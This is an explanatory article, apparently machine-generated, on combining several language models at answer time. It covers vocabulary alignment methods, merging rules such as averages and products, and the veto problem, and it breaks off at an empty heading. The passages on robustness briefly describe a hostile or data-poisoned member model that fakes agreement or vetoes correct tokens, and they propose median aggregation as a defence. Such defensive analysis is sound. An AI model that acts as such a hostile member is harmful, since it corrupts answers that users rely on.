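# Combining several language models at answer time, with consistency checks for robustness

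## What it means to combine language models while they answer

In an ensemble of language models, several models receive the same question and a program combines their outputs into one. This happens at answer time, which most papers call "test time" or "inference time", and the models are not retrained. The reason to combine models is that they have different strengths. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AdaFuse*, attribute the differences to training data, architecture and the way each model produces text, and observe that a model that excels at multi-step reasoning may be less reliable on general-knowledge questions. There are also many models to choose from. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, count more than 182,000 language models in the public library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download.

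In their survey of the field, Chen and colleagues distinguish ensembles from two related techniques. In an ensemble, every model has the same role in handling the user's question. Weight merging combines the parameters of several models into a single new model. Collaboration gives each model its own role and lets the models exchange messages.

The survey sorts ensembles by when they combine the models. Before inference, a router reads the question and picks the model that seems best suited to it. During inference, a program merges the models' partial outputs and feeds the merged text back to all of them. After inference, when each model has finished its answer, the program selects one or gives a few to another model, which writes a new answer. The survey also counts cascades as combining after inference. A cascade calls models one at a time, mostly from small to large, and stops at the first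 answer that looks good enough. Checking for agreement requires at least two outputs, so routing doesn't use it.

### Tokens, probabilities and confidence

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed, numbered list of tokens, and a fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits text into these tokens. Developers derive the vocabulary from a large body of text. Byte-pair encoding, a popular method, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins adjacent pieces that often occur together until the list reaches the intended size.

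Tokenizers built from different texts and with different rules split words differently. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" through many tokenizers. Fuyu's tokenizer split it into 4 tokens, Google's Gemini into 5, OpenAI's GPT-5 into 6, and Meta's early Llama models into 9. Vocabularies also differ in size. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 32,016 tokens for Meta's 2023 programming model CodeLlama, 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. Related models do not always share a vocabulary. Llama 3 and Llama 4 have less than half of theirs in common, according to *TokDrift* (2025), whereas the Chinese model Qwen2.5 and its programming variant use the same tokenizer.

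Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe two main families of decoding procedure, and a toy case shows the difference. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens:

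| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 |
| Sydney | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "Canberra" on every run. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "Sydney" in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the draw more varied. The three probabilities are roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2.

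Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

The sum runs over all tokens *v*. For the distribution above, the entropy is about 1.30 bits. It would be 0 if the model gave one city a probability of 1, and about 1.58 if all three cities were equally likely. Low entropy means the model is confident, but it may still be wrong.

### Three levels of merging

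Outputs can meet at each token, at each span of text (a few words, say), or only when whole answers are ready.

| Level | Access to each model | What it can correct | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token | Next-token probabilities, which the program translates into one vocabulary | A wrong token, before the rest of the answer builds on it | Every member runs at every step, and the program works over large vocabularies each time |
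| Span of text | Text fragments, and usually the probabilities that each model gives to the others' fragments | A wrong phrase, if some member proposes a better one | Every member writes fragments and scores those of the others |
| Whole answer | Text alone, if the method is a vote | A wrong final answer, if enough members have the right one | One full answer per member, plus a further model if the method ranks or rewrites answers |

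At the token level, each model computes its next-token distribution, the program merges the distributions and picks a token, and every model continues from the extended text. In most span-level methods, the models propose fragments, each model scores every fragment by the probability it assigns to the fragment's tokens, and the fragment with the best combined score is added to the answer. Some of these methods fix the span length in advance, for instance at four words, while Cool-Fusion has each model generate text until it reaches a word boundary shared by all the models. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) points out that both levels require the models to be at the same position in the text. Combining whole answers doesn't require this, because the models generate their answers independently. Chen and colleagues list a further level, at which the program chooses between complete reasoning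 steps, but they found only one method that uses it.

Papers differ in how they name and group these methods. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) groups merging spans with merging whole answers as "response-level" merging, while the survey groups it with merging tokens because both intervene while the text is still being generated.

The choice between combining models' probabilities and combining their text often depends on access. Many commercial models return text but not their probabilities, and text carries much less information. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) describes this loss as compression, because once a prediction has been turned into words, other models can only estimate how confident it was. For example, a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 both write "Canberra" under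 greedy decoding.

Where probabilities are available, Chen and colleagues expect merging at finer levels to make better use of them. Cui and colleagues are more reserved about merging at every token, because it takes more computation and the models' tokenizers do not match. Both can be right, since token-level merging has the most information available but also the most ways to fail. At any level, computation grows with the number of models (three of equal size need about three times the computation of one), and Xiao and Zhu caution that the benefit of adding models may shrink beyond a certain number.

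### Plain averaging and the negative ensemble

The simplest way to merge distributions is to average them. One model serves as the main model, and the ensemble writes in its vocabulary. The others are assistant models. Their probabilities first pass through an alignment, a mapping from each assistant's tokens to the main model's tokens; there are several ways to build one, and none is free of errors. With *N* assistants, the merged probability of a token *v* is

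$$p_{\text{ens}}(v) = w_{\text{main}}\,p_{\text{main}}(v) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\tilde{p}_i(v)$$

where $\tilde{p}_i$ is the distribution of assistant *i* after alignment, and the weights *w* are fixed, not negative, and add up to 1. With equal weights, each is $1/(N+1)$. Plain averaging stops there. Nothing in the formula checks whether the members agree, or whether one of them is talking nonsense.

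Let the main model hold the distribution from the toy case, and let a single assistant give Canberra 0.2, Sydney 0.7 and Melbourne 0.1:

| Token | Main model | Assistant | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The main model alone would have answered correctly, but the ensemble writes "Sydney". To prevent this, the main model would need a weight above 0.625, but fixing the weight that high would also reduce the assistant's influence on questions where the assistant is right. Favoring the more confident model would also fail here, because the assistant is wrong but has the lower entropy, about 1.16 bits compared with the main model's 1.30.

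Zeng and colleagues use the term "negative ensemble" for one that does this often enough to score below its best single member. This is a strict standard, and an ensemble can beat its average member and still fall short of it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports on groups of five models that vote on benchmark questions. In one set of groups, the most common answer was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the average member and 84.7% for the best member, which the experimenters identified on a separate half of the questions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that forecast how business ventures would fare. The forecasts of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the real outcomes. Averaging the forecasts of the three best models lowered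 this to about 0.69, and ensembles that included weaker models did worse still.

### Two meanings of consistency

In this literature, "consistency" can mean either self-consistency, which is agreement among one model's repeated answers, or cross-model agreement, which is agreement among different models. The discussion that follows is about cross-model agreement.

Self-consistency came first as a named method. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, asked a model to reason in writing before it answered, and used sampling to obtain 40 such answers to each question. They discarded the reasoning, kept the final answers, and returned the most frequent one:

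$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here *m* is the number of samples, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when sample *i* ended in answer *a* and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues called the method a "self-ensemble". They also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its sampled text, and got 74.1 per cent. The weighting did not help because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

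Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Xiao and Zhu illustrate self-consistency with a coin-tossing problem in which one sample ends in 3/8, another in 0.375 and a third in 1/3. The first two are equal and so form a majority, but a program that compares strings of characters would count three different answers. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. *PoTRE* (2026), which uses self-consistency with 8 and 16 samples as a baseline, compares strings when answers are short, and extends the method to free-form questions about finance by having a language model read all the samples and name the most common conclusion.

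More samples cannot repair an error that the model makes most of the time. The assistant in the toy case would write "Sydney" in seven samples out of ten, so taking more samples would only make "Sydney" more certain to win the vote. Adding a different model can overturn that majority. *Best-of-∞* (2025) compares the two approaches by calculating how each vote would turn out with unlimited samples. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reaches 90.0 per cent in that limit. A vote that gives it a weight of 0.7 and a second model, Phi-4-reasoning, a weight of 0.3 reaches 93.3 per cent. The gain is only one of the competition's thirty problems, but more samples from GPT-OSS-20B alone would not have produced it.

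Different models can agree on a whole answer, which is what a vote measures, or on the probability of a single token. Zeng and colleagues found that most earlier work had considered only agreement on whole answers. Their method, CoRE, compares probabilities token by token and gives less weight to tokens and models whose probabilities differ from the rest.

### Four faults that a robust ensemble has to withstand

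An ensemble is robust if it keeps its quality when something in it goes wrong. Four kinds of fault matter most.

1. Wrong token alignment. The mapping can send an assistant's probability to a token that stands for different text, and the merged distribution may then favour a token that no member found likely.
2. A much weaker member. Under equal weights a poor model counts for as much as a good one, and it can drag the result below what the good one would have achieved alone.
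3. Errors that the members share. Models tend to fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer, and combining them can then reinforce the mistake, as *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) describes. A check on agreement will not catch this, because the models do agree.
4. A faulty or hostile member. A model may return bad output because of a software fault, because someone planted harmful examples in its training data, or because an attacker controls it, and an attacker can shape the output to look like agreement.

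## Matching the vocabularies of different models

Models from different families number their tokens differently, so the 500th entry in a next-token distribution might stand for "river" in one model and for a comma in another. The distributions also differ in length because the vocabularies differ in size. Averaging them entry by entry would mix the probabilities of unrelated pieces of text.

The program therefore needs an alignment. Zeng and colleagues write it as a matrix $A_i$, with one row for every token of assistant *i* and one column for every token of the main model. The entry $A_i(v,u)$ is 1 if the assistant's token *v* corresponds to the main model's token *u*, and 0 if it does not. Multiplying the assistant's probabilities by this matrix gives the translated distribution:

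$$\tilde{p}_i = p_i A_i, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \tilde{p}_i(u) = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\,A_i(v,u)$$

Each token of the main model collects the probabilities of all the assistant tokens that correspond to it. Suppose the main model's vocabulary is "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne", and the assistant's is "Sydney", "Canberra", "Melb", with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.7 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

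"Sydney" and "Canberra" have exact counterparts, but "Melb" does not. Assigning its 0.1 probability to "Melbourne" is a guess, since the assistant might have been about to write "Melba". Leaving the row empty avoids the guess but drops the 0.1 from the translated distribution. Alignment methods differ mainly in how they handle tokens without exact counterparts.

*Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines vocabulary mapping more generally than as a fixed table of zeros and ones. The mapping can be any function that turns a model's distribution into one over a common vocabulary.

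### Closest spelling: MinED

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. MinED, short for minimum edit distance, matches each token in one vocabulary with the closest token in the other by this measure. It needs only the two vocabulary lists. It can match variants of a word, such as "get" and "gets", which are one insertion apart, but it can also match unrelated words, such as "cat" and "car", which are equally close. It is also slow, because matching a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens against one of 128,000 takes about 4 billion comparisons.

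Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration*, found very uneven results with MinED. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, a pair of models aligned this way beat its better member by 1.5 to 2.8 points. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 53.90 to 18.50 per cent, and in the cases they examined, the alignment had produced incomplete words. The format of the tests probably explains much of the difference. In the multiple-choice tests, the program only compared how likely the given options were. In GSM8K, the models wrote out their reasoning, so every broken word became part of the text they had to continue. The damage also depends on which models are combined, since an ensemble of four models with the same kind of alignment gained 2.66 points on GSM8K.

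### A union of vocabularies: GaC

GaC, short for "generation as classification", matches only tokens with identical text. In *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community*, Yu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) combine all the models' vocabularies into one, giving tokens with the same text a single entry. At each step, the program copies every model's probabilities into this combined vocabulary, averages them and picks a token. Each model's tokenizer then converts that token's text into the model's own tokens, and the model continues from there. The method requires no training and adds only one matrix multiplication and one tokenization per model at each step.

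GaC never moves a probability to different text, but it can split the vote when two models cut the same word differently. Suppose model A has a token for "Canberra" and model B has to write "Can" and then "berra":

| Token in the union | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Can | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sydney | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both models prefer Canberra, and the ensemble writes "Sydney".

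Yu and colleagues consider such conflicts rare enough to ignore in most cases. Most developers build their tokenizers with similar methods from similar web text, so the tokenizers tend to split common words the same way. For example, those of Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 both cut "alphabetically" into "alphabet" and "ically". Yu and colleagues ran 5,000 common English words through the tokenizers of several popular models, and every pair treated more than 90% of the words identically. This suggests that conflicts are rare in everyday English, but it is weak evidence about program code, chemical names, other languages, or the rare words that answers to hard questions often depend on.

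### Only the likeliest tokens: UniTE

UniTE also forms a union, but a much smaller one. According to *LLMBoost* (2025), UniTE combines only the *k* most probable tokens from each model. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, ran UniTE with *k* = 50, so two models contributed at most 100 candidates per step. In their table of methods, Chen and colleagues mark UniTE as designed for efficiency, but not GaC, EVA or DeePEn.

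When a model's vocabulary lacks one of the candidates, UniTE uses that model's tokenizer to find a prefix, a token that covers the beginning of the candidate. In the example above, model B's tokenizer would split "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", and model A's 0.6 would go to "Can". The average would then be 0.6 for "Can" and 0.4 for "Sydney", so the vote would no longer be split. However, a prefix is less specific than the whole word. Any probability that model A gives to "Canada" would also go to "Can", and the choice between the two words would depend on the next token.

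### Similar meaning: EVA

Rules based on spelling cannot connect "use" with "employ". Xu, Lu and Zhang (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble*, base their method, EVA, on embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a token, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Every model learns its own coordinate system, so the numbers of two models are not directly comparable. Their vocabularies usually overlap, though (Meta's LLaMA and the Chinese model TigerBot have 53% of their tokens in common), and EVA uses the shared tokens as a dictionary:

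1. It finds the matrix *U* that brings the two embeddings of each shared token as close together as possible. With *D* the set of shared pairs, $E^Q$ the assistant's embeddings and $E^P$ the main model's,
$$U = \arg\min_{U} \sum_{(i,j)\in D} \lVert E^Q_i U - E^P_j \rVert^2$$
2. It converts all the assistant's embeddings with *U* and scores the similarity of every assistant token to every main-model token.
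3. It removes noise. For each assistant token it keeps the ten highest scores and discards any below 0.1. It also drops tokens that have at least five remaining scores, all nearly equal, because tokens without real meaning tend to resemble many others to the same degree.

The resulting table takes up only about 1 MB. Its entries are similarity scores, so one token's probability can spread over several others, and the translated probabilities may not add up to 1.

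Xu and colleagues judge that about 82% of LLaMA's vocabulary received a meaningful match in Baichuan, a Chinese model. This count is generous because it includes pairs such as "use" and "utilize", and even "use" and a Chinese word of the same meaning, which would be out of place in an English answer. They also checked by hand 300 tokens per task that the models had ranked first. On average, about 95% of these matches were correct, so the errors fall mostly on tokens that the models seldom choose. The share ranged from 99.33% on questions typed into Google to 90.67% on one set of mathematics problems. The errors included an opening parenthesis matched with "H", and "of" matched with "in". Changing a symbol usually makes a formula wrong, though a near-synonym may do no harm in a sentence.

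EVA requires access to the models' embeddings and therefore to their weights. Huang and colleagues object that it also requires embeddings of the same length in every model. This may not be necessary, since Xu and colleagues report a successful ensemble of models with 6, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and embedding lengths usually differ across these sizes.

### A shared space: DeePEn

DeePEn, the method of Huang and colleagues, describes each token by its similarity to a set of anchors, which are all the tokens that appear in every model's vocabulary. A token's embedding differs from model to model, but its similarities to the anchors stay nearly the same, so these descriptions can be compared across models.

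For each model, the program computes the similarity of every token to every anchor and rescales each row so that it adds up to 1. This gives a matrix $\hat{R}_i$. At each step it then does the following:

1. It multiplies each model's distribution by that model's matrix, $r_i = p_i \hat{R}_i$. The result is a distribution over the anchors, which all models share.
2. It averages these distributions into $\bar{r}$.
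3. It searches for a distribution *p* over the main model's vocabulary for which $p\hat{R}_{\text{main}}$ comes close to $\bar{r}$. The search starts from the main model's own distribution and makes five small corrections.

DeePEn does not have to match each token to a single counterpart, and Zeng and colleagues expect it to cause less misalignment because its anchors are identical in all models. However, its five corrections give only an approximate answer, and their size needs tuning; Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.30. Yu and colleagues report that DeePEn adds 7 to 29% to the time for each token. Its matrices are also large: a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with 16,000 anchors needs a matrix of 512 million entries, whereas EVA needs 1 MB. DeePEn also assumes that differences between vocabularies barely affect the similarities among the shared tokens, which Huang and colleagues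 support with a comparison of a few models.

### Matching that depends on context

In a fixed table, a token has the same counterparts in every sentence. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion*, call this rigid, and also object that it ignores the probabilities. Their method, PTA-LLM, works on a text that both models have processed. It first pairs the positions in the two token sequences, and one token may be paired with several. At each pair of positions, it takes the ten most probable tokens of each model and looks for the cheapest way to turn the source model's probabilities *p* into the target model's probabilities *q*:

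$$\min_{G \ge 0} \sum_{x,y} c_{xy}\,G_{xy} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{y} G_{xy} = p(x), \quad \sum_{x} G_{xy} = q(y)$$

Here $G_{xy}$ is the amount of probability moved from source token *x* to target token *y*, and the cost $c_{xy}$ is the edit distance between them. This is an optimal transport problem. For each source token, PTA-LLM then keeps only the largest amount moved. The same token can thus have different counterparts in different sentences.

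PTA-LLM trains a single new model on the combined predictions of several, and it would not suit merging at answer time without changes, because the last constraint fixes the total that arrives at each token at *q*(*y*), the target model's own probability. Suppose an assistant model gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, while the main model, as the target, gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Only 0.3 of the assistant's 0.9 can go to "Canberra", and the other 0.6 has to go to "Sydney". PTA-LLM would keep the larger part, 0.6, and so would count the assistant's probability for Canberra towards Sydney.

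### Converting every model to bytes

Chan and colleagues avoid matching tokens altogether. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and every token spells a short run of bytes. Different token sequences can spell the same run, as "Canberra" and "Can" plus "berra" do. The probability of a byte string *x* is therefore the sum over all token sequences *y* that spell it:

$$p_{\text{bytes}}(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\kappa(y)=x} p_{\text{tokens}}(y)$$

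where $\kappa(y)$ is the byte string that *y* spells. In the example of the split vote, models A and B would both give 0.6 to the letter "C" and 0.4 to "S". There is no table of matches, so no match can be wrong.

Merging at the byte level takes more computation. A text has so many possible token sequences that, in practice, the program approximates the sum by following only the most promising ones. It also needs more steps, such as eight for "Canberra" instead of one or two. Chan and colleagues merge bytes only when the tokenizers differ, and otherwise merge tokens. Their best byte-level ensembles were more accurate than UniTE and GaC, but also used different merging rules, so the comparison does not show how much merging bytes contributed.

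### How an alignment goes wrong

In their paper on CoRE, Zeng and colleagues give an example of a wrong match from each of three methods. The tokens on the left come from the model OpenChat, and the tokens they were matched with come from InternLM. An underscore stands for a space.

| Method | Token | Wrong match | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinED | riv | _IV | The spellings are close only if capitals count as small letters. "riv" can begin "river", while "IV" is a Roman numeral. |
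| UniTE | _ind | indows | Both contain "ind", but the first begins a word such as "industry" and the second ends "Windows". |
| EVA | equation | align | Both words are commands for laying out formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, which could make their embeddings similar. |

A single wrong token match can spoil an answer even when the models agree on it. Zeng and colleagues asked an ensemble, with OpenChat as the main model and InternLM as the assistant, which substance from the adrenal gland the sympathetic nervous system needs to function. The expected answer was "epinephrine". After "epineph", the correct next token in OpenChat's vocabulary was "r". InternLM favored "rine", which also completes the word, but the alignment matched "rine" to "_r", an "r" with a space before it. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenChat gives "r" a probability of 0.6 and InternLM gives "rine" 0.9. The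 equal-weight average is then 0.45 for "_r" and only 0.30 for "r", so the ensemble breaks the word in two. CoRE fixes this case by giving "_r" less weight.

In three of these four errors, one token begins with a space and the other does not. A program can find such pairs before the ensemble runs.

### Choosing and checking an alignment

No study compares all these methods under equal conditions, and most published scores come from models from 2023 and 2024, so the choice of method has to rest mainly on how each one works.

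| Pair of models | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokenizer | None | Every token already has its exact counterpart |
| Different tokenizers that cut the text of the task mostly alike | GaC, or UniTE if speed matters | Most tokens match exactly |
| Tokenizers that often cut the text differently, as with rare words or code | Bytes, or UniTE if bytes are too slow | Different cuts do not split the vote |
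| Open weights, and a task in ordinary prose | DeePEn or EVA as alternatives | Tokens without an exact counterpart still contribute, and a near-synonym does little harm |

MinED is hard to recommend except for multiple-choice questions. Two models having the same family name doesn't mean that the first row of the table applies to them. For example, the vocabularies of Llama 3 and Llama 4 have little overlap.

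Researchers disagree on how to choose the main model. Huang and colleagues choose the model that scores best on a set of trial questions. Xu and colleagues choose the one with the largest vocabulary, because its tokens are more often whole words. A model with a smaller vocabulary can split a whole word such as "subject" into its usual tokens, but if the ensemble writes "sub" first, a model that normally uses the whole word may have to continue from an unfamiliar fragment. When one model is clearly better than the others, choosing by accuracy seems safer, since the main model's own probabilities need no translation.

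A check can begin by running both models' tokenizers on a few thousand words from the intended task and counting how often they split the text the same way. This is more informative than using Yu and colleagues' list of common words. The comparison must treat different symbols for a space as equal. Llama 3's vocabulary marks a leading space with "Ġ", while the older LLaMA uses a character resembling an underscore, so a program that compares the raw strings would miss thousands of tokens that are otherwise identical. The special tokens that end an answer also have different names in different model families and need matching by hand.

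The next step is to inspect the table itself, starting with matches that change a leading space, a capital letter, a digit or the script. Errors in rarely used tokens matter little, so it also helps to repeat Xu and colleagues' check by hand on tokens the assistant ranks first in the actual task. If the error rate is about 5%, checking 300 tokens estimates it to within roughly 2.5 percentage points.

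Finally, one can test the alignment by giving the assistant model all the weight and having it write through the alignment. If it then answers clearly fewer questions correctly than it does in its own vocabulary, the alignment is the likely cause, because no other model influenced the text.

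## Choosing a merging rule: averages or rules that demand agreement

After alignment puts every model's distribution into one vocabulary, each token has several probabilities, which the program must combine into one. Most methods average them, sometimes with unequal weights. Other rules handle disagreement between models very differently, and the choice of rule can determine whether an ensemble beats its best member.

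### One family of rules

Chan and colleagues place the common rules on a single scale, the generalized means. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that model *k* gives to *x*, which can be a token or a whole answer, and let the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The merged probability is

$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\sum_{k} w_k\,p_k(x)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. The parameter $\tau$ (tau) sets how much the lowest probabilities count. At a very low $\tau$ only the lowest one matters, and at a very high $\tau$ only the highest.

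| $\tau$ | Rule | Value before dividing by *Z* | Divergence from member *k* that the rule minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | Minimum | $\min_k p_k(x)$ | $\log \max_x \Phi(x)/p_k(x)$ |
| $-1$ | Harmonic mean | $\left(\sum_k w_k/p_k(x)\right)^{-1}$ | $\sum_x (\Phi(x)-p_k(x))^2/p_k(x)$ |
| $0$ | Product | $\prod_k p_k(x)^{w_k}$ | $\sum_x \Phi(x)\log\left(\Phi(x)/p_k(x)\right)$ |
| $1$ | Average | $\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)$ | $\sum_x p_k(x)\log\left(p_k(x)/\Phi(x)\right)$ |
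| $+\infty$ | Maximum | $\max_k p_k(x)$ | $\log \max_x p_k(x)/\Phi(x)$ |

The formula is undefined at $\tau = 0$, but it approaches the product as $\tau$ approaches 0. With two equally weighted models, this limit is the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together.

A divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Every rule except the minimum and the maximum gives the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of divergences from the members. Those two minimize the largest single divergence instead. The product and the average both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but in opposite directions. For the product, the divergence is infinite if the ensemble gives some probability to an answer that a member gives zero probability, and for the average, it is infinite if the ensemble gives zero probability to an answer that a member gives some.

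The whole family of rules splits in the same way. When $\tau$ is 0 or less, the rules are agreement-seeking, because an answer's merged probability is zero if any member gives it zero probability. When $\tau$ is above 0, an answer's merged probability is nonzero if any member gives it a nonzero probability. Chan and colleagues call these rules "coverage-seeking".

### Why sampling from an average cannot beat the best member

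Suppose a program averages the members' probabilities for whole answers and then samples one answer. Such an average is called a mixture. If *C* is the set of correct answers, the chance of drawing one is

$$\sum_{x\in C}\Phi(x) = \sum_k w_k \sum_{x\in C} p_k(x)$$

$$\le \max_k \sum_{x\in C} p_k(x)$$

The first line swaps the order of two sums to show that the mixture's accuracy is the weighted average of the members' accuracies. The second line follows because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry. Chan and colleagues think this explains why, as the UniTE paper reported, averaging ensembles do worse than their better member when the members differ a lot in quality.

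The bound applies to sampling, and greedy decoding can escape it. Let model A give the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong answer X 0.6, while model B gives the right answer 0.4 and a different wrong answer, Y, 0.6:

| | Right answer | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product or minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

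Sampling from the average is right 40% of the time, the same as sampling from either model. Greedy decoding gets the question wrong with either model alone but right with the average, because the two models make different errors. The product eliminates both errors and is always right. Sampling from the maximum is right only 25% of the time, which is worse than either model alone.

Real models rarely give an answer exactly zero probability. If each model gave 0.01 to the other's error and 0.59 to its own, the product would give the right answer about 0.72, still far above 0.4.

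The bound also applies only to mixtures of whole answers. Fu and colleagues point out that sampling a token from the weighted average of the models' distributions is the same as picking a model at random, with the weights as probabilities, and letting it choose the token. An ensemble that averages token by token therefore picks a model again for every token, whereas a mixture of whole answers picks one model for the whole answer.

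Averaging at each step can be more or less accurate than the mixture. Suppose an answer has two steps, and model A gets the first right with probability 0.9 and the second with 0.5, while model B has the reverse. Each model alone is right 45% of the time, and so is the mixture, but averaging at each step gives 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If A instead has 0.9 at both steps and B has 0.5 at both, the mixture is right 53% of the time, while averaging at each step still gives 49%. Plain averaging keeps the models' weights fixed. To reproduce the mixture exactly, the program would have to update the weights before every new token, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the last token and then rescaling.

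Averaging by token sometimes beats the best member. Fu and colleagues sampled from the average of two small Qwen models that scored 79.77 and 79.39 per cent on GSM8K, and the pair reached 83.14. The gain was this large partly because they tried averaging weights in steps of 0.1 and reported the best result, and partly because they merged only each model's five most probable tokens, which removes unlikely tokens that sampling would occasionally pick. The same pair gained nothing on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, where the models scored 66.75 and 39.54 per cent separately and 66.05 together.

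### The veto problem

Unlike averaging, rules that demand agreement let a single model block the right answer. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, call the product "pessimistic" and even "dictatorial" for this reason. In the next example, model A is nearly certain of the right answer, model B nearly rules it out, and both give some probability to the same wrong answer.

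| | Right answer | Shared error | Another error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.117 | 0.883 | 0 |
| Product | 0.354 | 0.646 | 0 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.200 | 0.345 |
| Maximum | 0.476 | 0.159 | 0.365 |

Neither model gives the shared error the highest probability, but all three agreement-seeking rules choose it because every other answer has a very low probability under at least one model. The average and the maximum both choose the right answer.

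Razafindralambo and colleagues looked for values of $\tau$ that are safe in general. They judged a merged distribution by its log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true outcome. They proved that for any $\tau$ from 0 to 1, the merged distribution's log-likelihood is never lower than the average of its members' log-likelihoods. First, a generalized mean with $\tau$ at or above 0 is at least as large as the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the average of the members' logarithms. Second, when $\tau$ is at most 1, the values add up to 1 or less before they are divided by *Z*, so the division never lowers them.

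Outside that range the guarantee fails, and rules with a negative $\tau$ fail where members disagree. In the veto example, the members' average log-likelihood for the right answer corresponds to a probability of 0.095, but the minimum gives it 0.091. Rules with $\tau$ above 1 fail where members agree. In the first example, both models gave the right answer a probability of 0.4, and the maximum cut this to 0.25.

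The guarantee only compares the ensemble with its average member rather than its best one. It also covers only probabilities, not which answer the ensemble picks. In the veto example, the product easily meets the guarantee, with 0.354 against 0.095, but still picks the wrong answer.

Wrong or missing token matches can also cause a veto. In the earlier example of GaC's split vote, "Canberra" and "Can" each have a probability of zero in one of the two models. The average gave "Sydney" a narrow lead, but the product would give it all the probability. This may explain the results in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025), where simple ways of matching vocabularies mostly worked well with averaging but failed catastrophically in some cases with the product. That paper still favors the product in principle, because a token drawn from an average may have a high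 probability in only one model, and the other models then have to continue from text to which they assign low probability.

A hostile model could deliberately veto every correct token by giving it a probability near zero. Taking the median of the probabilities from three or more models prevents any single model from doing this.

### Products of tokens and products of whole answers

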